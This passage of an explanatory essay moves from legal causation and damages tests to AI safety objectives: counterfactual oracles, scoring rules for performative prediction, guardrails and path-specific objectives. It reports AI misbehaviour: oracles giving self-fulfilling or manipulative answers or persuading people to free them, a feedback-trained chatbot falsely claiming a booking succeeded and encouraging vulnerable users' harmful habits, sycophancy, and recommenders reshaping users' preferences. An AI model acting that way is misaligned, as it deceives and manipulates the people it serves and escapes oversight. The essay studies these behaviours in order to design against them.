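In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless let the claim go to a jury. Four of its judges reasoned that the injury was the lost chance itself. Under their approach, a family whose full loss was $1 million would receive 14% of it, or $140,000.

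The 14% is a forecast, like the family's estimate in May of how the garden would do. Once a patient has died, the relevant group is smaller. Of 100 such patients, 75 die after a late diagnosis. If a prompt diagnosis never makes anyone worse off, 61 of those would have died anyway and 14 would have lived. The chance that the delay made the difference to a patient who died is therefore 14/75, or about 19%. (Without that assumption, the survival rates give only a range.)

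The same arithmetic casts doubt on the ordinary rule when the prognosis is better. Suppose a delay cuts survival from 60% to 40%. A court that asks only whether the patient would probably have survived with proper care would award full damages for every death. But of the 60 patients in 100 who die after the delay, only 20 would have lived with proper care, so the delay caused one in three of the deaths.

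In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two against compensating a patient for a lost chance of survival. A doctor had mistaken a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving for ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, reasoned that the law treats events as having definite causes even when nobody knows what they are. On that view, the delay either changed the patient's outcome or did not, and the percentages only measure our uncertainty about which.

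### Measuring the loss

After finding a cause, a court also needs a baseline to decide how much the defendant owes. In negligence, this is usually the position the victim would have been in without the wrong. Applied literally, that baseline would have given Kingston nothing, since the other fire would have burned his timber. The court awarded him the full value, in effect comparing his position with a world that had neither fire.

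Later misfortunes raise the same problem. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons had to amputate. The House of Lords made the driver keep paying for the original disability. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), an employer's carelessness halved a man's earning capacity, and an unrelated disease later left him unable to work at all. The same court ended the employer's liability when the disease disabled him, because he would have lost his earnings anyway.

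In contract law, a court can compare the victim's position with the one they would have had if the other party had kept the promise or had never made it. Suppose a bakery agrees to pay $100,000 on delivery for an oven that is worth $130,000 to it. The bakery spends $20,000 strengthening its floor, work that is useless without the oven. The seller then fails to deliver, so the bakery loses the $20,000 it spent.

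- Had the seller kept the promise, the bakery would be ahead by 130 − 100 − 20 = $10,000. It needs $30,000 to reach that position, which lawyers call expectation damages.
- Had the seller never made the promise, the bakery would be at zero. It needs $20,000, which lawyers call reliance damages.

Courts normally award expectation damages, but they award reliance damages when the lost profit is too uncertain to prove. If the oven had been worth only $110,000, the bakery would have lost $10,000 even if the seller had kept the promise, and expectation damages would be $10,000. American courts would also reduce the reliance award to $10,000 if the seller could prove that the bakery would have lost money on the deal.

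The choice of damages affects whether sellers keep their promises. Suppose another customer offers $125,000 for the oven before delivery. With expectation damages, a seller who breaks the promise would keep $125,000 − $30,000 = $95,000, which is less than the $100,000 the bakery pays. With reliance damages, the seller would keep $105,000 and so would break the promise, although the oven is worth more to the bakery than to the new customer.

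### A crash on Autopilot

A case against Tesla shows how hard it can be to say what would have happened with a safer machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

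According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee of them or brake. Tesla told NPR (2025) that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it. McGee's distraction was a but-for cause, since he admitted that he could have stopped if he had been watching the road, but a defect could also have been one.

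The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three further features, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) recounts. Each calls for a different comparison:

- Geofencing would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road. The question is then whether McGee would have reached for his phone without it. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that any answer would be speculative.
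- Camera monitoring would have checked that he was watching the road. But he had already received five audible warnings on that drive, so it is unclear whether another would have made him look up.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might have stopped the car whatever he did. Another of the plaintiffs' experts had not said conclusively that the existing emergency brakes should have engaged.

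The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This changes the baseline from the same Tesla with an extra feature to the other cars on sale at the time. That comparison is relevant to whether Tesla's design was reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the missing features would have saved Benavides Leon.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible (快科技 [Kuai Keji], 2026) and awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against it. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the Chamber's case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

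The same appeals court has applied the but-for test strictly to Tesla's products before. *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal* (Konnath, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the court rejected a father's claim over his son's death in a crash because he had no evidence that a fire retardant in the battery would have saved the boy. The rule for two fires would help the plaintiffs in the Autopilot case little. Casemine describes Florida's version as a narrow exception for independent causes that were each sufficient to cause the harm, and nobody argues that the missing safety features would have caused this crash if the driver had been attentive.

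### Using legal tests as objectives

Designers of objectives for automated agents can borrow several of these ideas. Reasonable care could serve as the default action where doing nothing is dangerous. The NESS test can identify both fires as causes, but it cannot supply a penalty by itself because it doesn't measure how much worse off anyone is.

Market-share liability may be more useful. A company that expects to pay for 30% of the injuries has a reason to make its pills safer, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to its pills. An objective that penalizes an agent for expected harm works the same way, if someone can estimate the harm.

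All-or-nothing tests are riskier. Suppose a hospital treats only patients with Herskovits's prognosis and pays damages only when a patient would probably have survived with proper care. It could delay every diagnosis, cause 14 more deaths per 100 patients and pay nothing, because each patient would probably have died even with proper care. An agent that maximised its score under this rule would have no incentive to diagnose patients promptly.

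Judges can respond to such a gap when a case exposes it, as they did in Washington. They also rule after the event, when both sides have had a chance to produce evidence and question each other's experts, and they can shift the burden of proof, as in *Summers*. Legislatures can change the test, as Congress did in 1991 when it amended employment law so that some claims no longer required but-for causation, a change the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Burrage*. An agent choosing an action, by contrast, has only a forecast of its effects, and it may act on a faulty rule thousands of times before anyone reviews the results.

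## Predictors rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It may still need penalties for side effects, because people act on its answers, so an answer can change the events it describes. A performative prediction is one that changes the chance of the event it predicts.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A confident answer attracts money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. All three answers are self-consistent, meaning that they remain correct after people read them. The oracle therefore has to choose among them on some basis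 other than accuracy, and its choice largely determines what happens to the company.

Suppose the designers score the oracle on what actually happens, using the Brier penalty. This is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the oracle announces p and the true chance is q, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

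The first term measures the error and the second measures how uncertain the event is. An oracle with no influence on q can reduce only the error, so its best answer is the true chance. An oracle whose answer affects q can also gain by making the event more predictable. Heitzig gives an equation for how the founder and investors react, which yields these penalties:

| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Average penalty |
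|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The oracle does best by announcing certain failure or certain success, although neither answer is correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes this as a general problem, because standard scoring rules reward a predictor for making outcomes more extreme, and the best-scoring predictions usually stop being accurate once people read them.

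Most predictors learn from past data they could not have influenced, so it isn't obvious that they would behave this way. Hudson lists several ways it could happen. A system might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever predictor has the best record. A system trained on historical data might keep maximising its score after release, when its answers do have effects.

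### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst, an arbitrarily capable oracle with at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it from its confinement. Their counterfactual oracle is a design that gives it nothing to gain from such an answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle produces an answer, o, which nobody reads yet.
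2. A random device decides whether an erasure event occurs. This happens rarely, say one time in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people see the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known, compares it with o and pays the reward.

Suppose the reward after an erasure is −(F − o)², and erasure has probability c. The oracle's expected reward is then

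−c × [variance of F after an erasure + (average of F after an erasure − o)²].

The oracle cannot change c, and it cannot change F after an erasure because nobody has read its answer. It can only reduce the last term, and its best answer is the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. Manipulating readers earns the oracle no reward, because people read the answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero. The oracle's score therefore depends only on what happens when nobody reads the answer, and the objective does not subtract a baseline from the actual result.

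Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the network's target was 6, but publishing that figure raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which would have matched the profit after being published, was 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions and stayed above zero when people did.

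### Versions without real erasures

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram with two linked copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy, and its reward depends only on the other. The paper's example of a self-fulfilling prediction is an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If people trust the oracle enough, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle gets full reward. In the twin network, its reward depends on whether the company would have gone bankrupt if nobody had read the prediction.

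Nobody can observe both copies for the same company in the same week. Erasing some answers at random solves this by providing a sample of real cases in which nobody reads the answer. These cases are enough because the oracle answers in advance, so it needs only the average over possible outcomes, as in the family's May forecast for the garden.

Holtman moves the erasures into the oracle's model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle gives real people the answer that would best describe the future of that imaginary world. No real answer has to be erased, but the oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, which never really happens. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, since they learned nothing about the current question then either.

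Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, compares the design with ordinary supervised training of a classifier, where the training process compares the system's output with an independently produced label. On this view, an erasure selects the current case for training. Dai credits the idea to Paul Christiano, whose *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes choosing training cases at random after the system has responded to them. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently in training and in use.

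This comparison makes the counterfactual oracle seem more familiar, but it also shows that the design has the usual weaknesses of machine learning. Dai notes that the system may perform badly while it adapts to new conditions, and that training may produce a system that pursues something other than low error. Dai first wrote that independent labels rule out self-confirming predictions, but later withdrew the claim. Commenters on the post pointed out that a capable system could still reduce its error by tampering with the grading or the labels.

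### A warning that prevents what it predicts

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Whether that is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

| Announced risk | Extra care | Actual risk | Average penalty |
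|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No prediction here matches the death rate that results from announcing it. A predictor scored on actual outcomes does best by announcing 70%, the highest prediction that doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

Suppose patients get no extra care when the answer is erased. A counterfactual oracle then predicts a 90% chance of death, the staff read this and give extra care, and only 20% of patients die. The 90% figure is wrong when the staff read it, but it leads them to the right treatment. Holtman observes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead us to prevent the predicted outcome. But the patient's relatives would be badly misled if they took the 90% as the patient's actual chance of dying.

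The result also depends on what people do after an erasure. Suppose the staff give extra care whenever the screen is blank. The risk after an erasure is then 20%, so an accurate counterfactual oracle announces 20%. The staff read this, withhold extra care, and 90% of the patients die. The oracle manipulated nobody and answered its question correctly, but the staff took a forecast that assumed extra care as a reason not to give it.

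Heitzig objects more generally that anyone who has read an answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in. This objection is strong when the reader wants to know what will happen, as an investor might, but weaker when they want to know what will happen if they do nothing, provided that they really do nothing when an answer is erased.

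### Rare feedback, checkable questions and leaks

The oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, and questions about next year take at least a year to score. Erasing useful answers can also harm people. Among 10,000 of the intensive care patients, about 100 would have their warnings erased. If they got no extra care, about 90 of them would die instead of 20.

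An automatic system must be able to check the answer without help from anyone who has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure. They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People can read its answer before scoring it, so they can ask about matters that require human judgement, such as which research project to fund. But this oracle's reward depends on what happens in the actual world, where people have read its answer, so it can gain by picking a self-fulfilling answer from the list.

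Information can also leak between oracles. If the staff put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer and may have been influenced by it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. This is harder to enforce when the oracles belong to different organisations. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups building their own oracles to predict the stock market. Each oracle would learn from cases where its own answer was erased but traders could still read the others' answers, so the oracles could learn from one another to make manipulative predictions.

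The design also assumes that an oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call such a predictor myopic. It gives the best prediction each time and doesn't use early answers to make later questions easier. An oracle that also maximized its reward for later questions could use an answer that people read to make the world more predictable, then collect the reward when a later answer is erased unread.

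Some training methods would encourage this. A commenter on Dai's post described one that leaves a system unchanged when it succeeds and replaces it with a random one when it fails. In the long run, the surviving systems are those whose behaviour makes future success likely, including by influencing people. The commenter later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, but thought it still applied to evolutionary methods.

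### Forecasts conditional on the response

The intensive care unit could avoid these problems by asking for two forecasts, one assuming the patient gets extra care and one assuming they don't. The correct answers are 20% and 90% respectively, whichever option the staff choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts of this kind. A familiar example is the UN climate panel's temperature projections for different levels of air pollution.

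Conditioning on the response works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through that response. If patients who hear a bleak forecast lose hope and do worse under the same treatment, the forecast still changes the risk it describes. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables affect which, we can guarantee that a correct forecast exists if and only if the response blocks every route from forecast to outcome.

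A predictor does not necessarily have a reason to report a correct forecast, even when one exists. If it reports honestly, the staff give extra care and its average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it announces a 95% risk with extra care and 90% without, the staff withhold the extra care. The 90% forecast is then correct, and the average penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody discovers that the 95% forecast is false, because nobody receives extra care. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of misreporting in general.

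The first of their two repairs rewards the predictor for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, extra care raises survival by 70 percentage points. If survival is worth 1 point, steering the staff away from extra care would lose the predictor 0.7 points on average, more than an accuracy bonus of at most 0.5 points could make up. This repair requires a decision-maker who always picks the action that looks best, a known measure of what they value, and a known minimum difference in value between the actions. It also rewards the predictor for what actually happens, which the counterfactual oracle was meant to avoid.

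The other repair removes the q(1 − q) term from the penalty, so that the predictor is penalized only for its error. The scorer doesn't know q but can estimate the error without bias from at least two repeated outcomes for each response that people choose. Steering people towards a more predictable option then doesn't improve the predictor's score, but it doesn't worsen it either, because false forecasts for options that nobody chooses still go unpenalized. Honesty about every option becomes strictly best only if people sometimes choose each one.

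### Competing predictors

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that looks best.

Suppose one predictor honestly reports that the risk with extra care is 20%, while the other reports 95%. The staff believe the honest forecast and give the care. The honest predictor's average penalty is 0.16 and the other's is 0.72, so the honest predictor scores +0.56 and the other scores −0.56. If both report 95%, the staff withhold extra care and both score zero. Either could gain 0.56 by switching to the honest forecast, so they have no stable way to mislead the staff together.

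The baseline here is the other predictor's accuracy. Subtracting it changes behaviour because it depends on which action the staff take. Choosing an easier case helps both predictors equally, so neither gains an advantage. In a discussion of the proposal, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson adds that making the world less predictable gives no predictor an advantage either, because it hurts them all equally.

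Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. But two copies of one system with a shared aim might pass up the chance to gain 0.56 from each other. In a simple simulated environment, training on this objective made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned.

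### Answering with a set

Heitzig still asks about the world in which people read the answer, but lets the oracle reply with a set of probabilities. The aim is to remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent answers without changing its influence on the reader.

A set of probabilities is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly those that could result when readers adopt any part of the set as their answer and act on it. The oracle must report the smallest such set. To find it, we start with the chance of success if the oracle gives no information, which is 0.4 for the start-up. We then add 0.31, the chance that would result from announcing 0.4, and keep adding the results of announcing any part of the set so far. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists.

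The answer is simpler if the oracle can report only intervals. Suppose a higher announcement never lowers the chance of success, small changes in the announcement have small effects, and announcing a range always produces a result between the lowest and highest results that announcing a single value from it would produce. The interval then runs from the no-information value to the self-consistent value we would reach by repeatedly announcing the latest result. For the start-up, the announcements would fall from 0.40 to 0.31 to 0.23 and approach 0.10, so the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.4".

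This leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although the start-up would probably succeed if the oracle announced either. Heitzig also defines a version that includes every self-consistent answer. In a worked example where uncertainty unsettles the founder, this version gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use to her. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so whoever chooses between them takes over some of the discretion that the method removes from the oracle.

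Sets are even less helpful for the intensive care patients. The no-information risk is 90%, announcing 90% lowers it to 20%, and announcing 20% raises it back to 90%. The smallest interval is therefore 20% to 90%, and the staff can't learn from it that extra care makes the difference, as they could from a pair of conditional forecasts.

The method also needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, including those the oracle never announces. Outcomes can test only the estimate for the answer the oracle gives. A system that distorted the other estimates could still steer the result, even though a fixed rule makes the final selection.

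### Training that never uses a prediction's effects

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system that separates prediction from the choice of what to announce. Its Predictor learns from a fixed set of past records and estimates how likely a statement is, given those records. Training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. If developers later observe those effects, they can add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run.

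The Predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely the start-up would be to succeed if the system announced 0.9. Separate software looks for an announcement that would still be correct once released. If it finds several, it must choose between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers the set-valued answer as another rule for this step.

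Bengio and colleagues call this training consequence-invariant. Formally, the training must proceed in the same way if we swap the labels of futures that were equally likely beforehand, like heads and tails in future coin tosses. They illustrate the idea with a number that drifts up or down, partly in response to the Predictor's announcements. A Predictor with this symmetry can't always steer the number towards 5, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the mirror image. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition does not rule out every kind of steering.

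Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares two predictions of harm. Let h₁ be the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, and h₀ the chance if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if

log(h₁/(1 − h₁)) − log(h₀/(1 − h₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers set. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.7, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold it.

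Abstaining is thus a baseline. It resembles the stepwise inaction baseline for side effects, because the guardrail changes one answer at a time and leaves the system's other behaviour alone. Small increases can therefore add up. Fifty answers that each raised the left side by 0.1 would together raise a 1% risk to about 60%. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem also compares the whole period of use with a system that always abstains.

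The guardrail would prevent the mistake in the cautious hospital, where staff give extra care when they see no answer. There, abstaining leads to a 20% risk of death and announcing 20% leads to a 90% risk. The left side is about 3.6, so the guardrail withholds the answer if the threshold is lower than that. But if the staff give no extra care without an answer, the risk is 90% when the system abstains. Announcing 70% also leaves the risk at 90%, so the guardrail allows it, although announcing 90% would have saved most patients. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes withholding an answer is the safe option.

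Their safety theorem puts an upper limit of C × R on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too much even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share that dangerous Predictors make up at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000.

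Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the effects of predictions. They do not measure either for a real system. The theorem also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and interactions between several Predictors. It calculates the risk of harm using the training records and the assumptions built into the system, so both the Predictor and its guardrail could miss a danger that the records don't reveal.

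## Objectives that give no credit for changing people

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. A recommender system, which chooses posts or videos for its users, cannot work that way, because users can't click on posts they never see. Its designers want to reward it for showing people things they like, but not for changing their tastes to make them easier to please.

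An ordinary objective rewards a system both for satisfying people's preferences and for changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a recommender maximising its total reward over time gains by influencing users now if that makes later rewards easier to obtain. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. There may be more content to suit them, and strong tastes may produce more clicks than mild ones.

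Satisfaction ratings may not reveal that an AI system has changed someone in a way they would have objected to beforehand. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health and support her old habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

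### Chatbots trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn such behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to win positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user could not see. It learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users described temptations such as drugs or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who gave positive feedback for encouragement.

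The chatbot also learned to tell users apart when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, giving those users harmful advice and behaving normally with the rest. Real users would probably be harder to tell apart, because the researchers had a model write hints into each vulnerable user's background that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

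Some evidence also comes from real users. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree. OpenAI later said that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and that this may have contributed, along with other changes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that when users rated real conversations that had the potential to disempower them, they gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than users did overall. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage more such conversations.

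### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive by changing how the agent calculates its reward. They first separate delicate state from robust state. Delicate state is any part of the world that is hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, which might include a person's political beliefs. Robust state is everything else, such as how much bandwidth the recommendations use.

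Let Z(a) be the delicate state that results from action a, and let U be the total reward. An ordinary agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(a))].

A path-specific objective replaces the delicate state with the one that a default action, written ā, would have produced:

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

The agent still gets credit for effects that reach the reward by other routes, but none for effects that pass through the delicate state. (Path-specific harm leaves out chosen routes in a similar way.) Farquhar and colleagues call the substituted values the natural distribution, and suggest three ways to estimate it:

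- Simulate how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy.
- Apply a rule for how it usually develops.
- Keep it at its current value.

Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive would return.

Holtman gives an example with numbers in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A recommender suggests posts one after another and earns a point for each click, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. They click on a cat post 50% of the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click on every panda post that follows. With two suggestions, the average numbers of clicks are:

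| Posts suggested | Opinion can change | Opinion held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, cat | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cat, panda | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Panda, cat | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Panda, panda | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Two panda posts get 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80 clicks if the first one wins the user over, but 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 if the user's opinion stays the same. The ordinary optimum is therefore two panda posts, while the path-specific optimum is two cat posts. Cat posts get only slightly fewer clicks here, but the gap grows with the number of suggestions. With five, pandas get 2.0 clicks and cats 0.97.

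A path-specific agent can still respond to changes it did not seek. If the user already loved pandas, it would suggest pandas. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent fetching ice cream. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route. But if a random move accidentally pushes the person into the river, the agent then takes the short route.

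This objective does not penalize the push itself. If delay is not penalized either, pushing the person in and then taking the long route also scores 1, so the agent is indifferent between pushing and not pushing.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought it was fine to win loyalty through good service. Copies of the best-scoring recommenders periodically replaced the worst. Scoring them by the path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, whichever way the researchers estimated the natural distribution. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

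### Natural preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method instead estimates, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users. A model learns from records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose. It infers each user's preferences, then simulates how they would develop under a new recommender. For comparison, it also simulates how they would develop under a recommender that shows items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under this random recommender natural preference shifts.

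They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores. These measure how engaging the recommended items are according to users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. The tests used simulated users, so the researchers knew the true preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on current preferences only | Trained on all three |
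|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Training on all three scores raised their total from 6.3 to 16.1 but reduced current engagement by about 30%. The higher total is unsurprising because the second recommender was trained to maximise it.

In a harder test, the designer has only the learned model of users. A recommender trained against that model achieved a true total of 15.5, almost as high as before. But the model overestimated the total for a recommender trained on current preferences alone, putting it at 7.2, more than twice the true figure of 3.4. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated the gap between them.

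Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a recommender that plans ahead gains by manipulating users. Their results show that the penalty can reduce this manipulation, but not how common such manipulation is on real platforms.

### Which preferences should do the scoring?

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives. Four of them differ mainly in whose judgement they use: the person as they were at the start, as they are at each step, as they end up, or as they would have been without the system.

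In one example, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, showing him one is worth −100, but it also turns him into a believer, who would rate it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. Showing him conspiracy theories at each of five steps then scores:

- −500 by his initial preferences;
- −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 by his current preferences at each step;
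- 500 by his final preferences;
- −500 by his natural preferences, since he would not have become a believer without the system.

Current and final preferences therefore favour converting Bob, while initial and natural preferences favour leaving him alone. But two other examples go the other way. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he took it up. And readers of a news site enjoy clickbait at first, but it makes them lose trust in the site's recommendations. Carroll and colleagues work out what the best policy would be under each objective:

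| Preferences used | Bob | Derek | News readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leave him alone | Urge him to write | Always clickbait |
| Current | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Urge him to write until the last step | Always news |
| Natural | Leave him alone | Urge him to write | Always clickbait |

Scoring by initial or natural preferences works badly for Derek and the readers because it leaves out the damage. Without the system, Derek would still admire poets and the readers would still trust the site, so the objective keeps using those opinions while Derek is miserable and the readers are disillusioned. A path-specific objective that treated readers' trust as delicate would also leave out the damage. Under final preferences, the system stops urging Derek just before the end, so that he admires poets again when his preferences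 are used for scoring.

Optimizing for initial preferences can also keep people from changing their minds. If Bob were already a believer when the system started, the system would keep him one, and would try to win him back if he changed his mind. Using natural preferences allows for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, but gives no credit for helping someone develop further than that.

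### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific agent can still change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. But if the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalise that user, a recommender with no incentive to change the user's politics would still show those posts to get clicks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, and the delicate state was not stable in their own simulated readers.

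Armstrong and Gorman show how an agent can keep manipulating people even after designers try to remove the incentive. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. To prevent this, the designers have the matching system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

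But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the data, the player's opinion and skill always change together, so the system cannot learn which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to skill, it keeps choosing opponents with maces even when the player's opinion is held fixed.

Researchers who had developed the method agreed in the comments that it does not rule out side effects. They changed the name of the incentive it removes to "instrumental control incentive", to make clear that it covers only influence the agent uses as a means to its goal. Armstrong's side replied that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Holtman suggested holding the player's skill fixed as well, but noted that each such addition makes the agent worse at maximising purchases.

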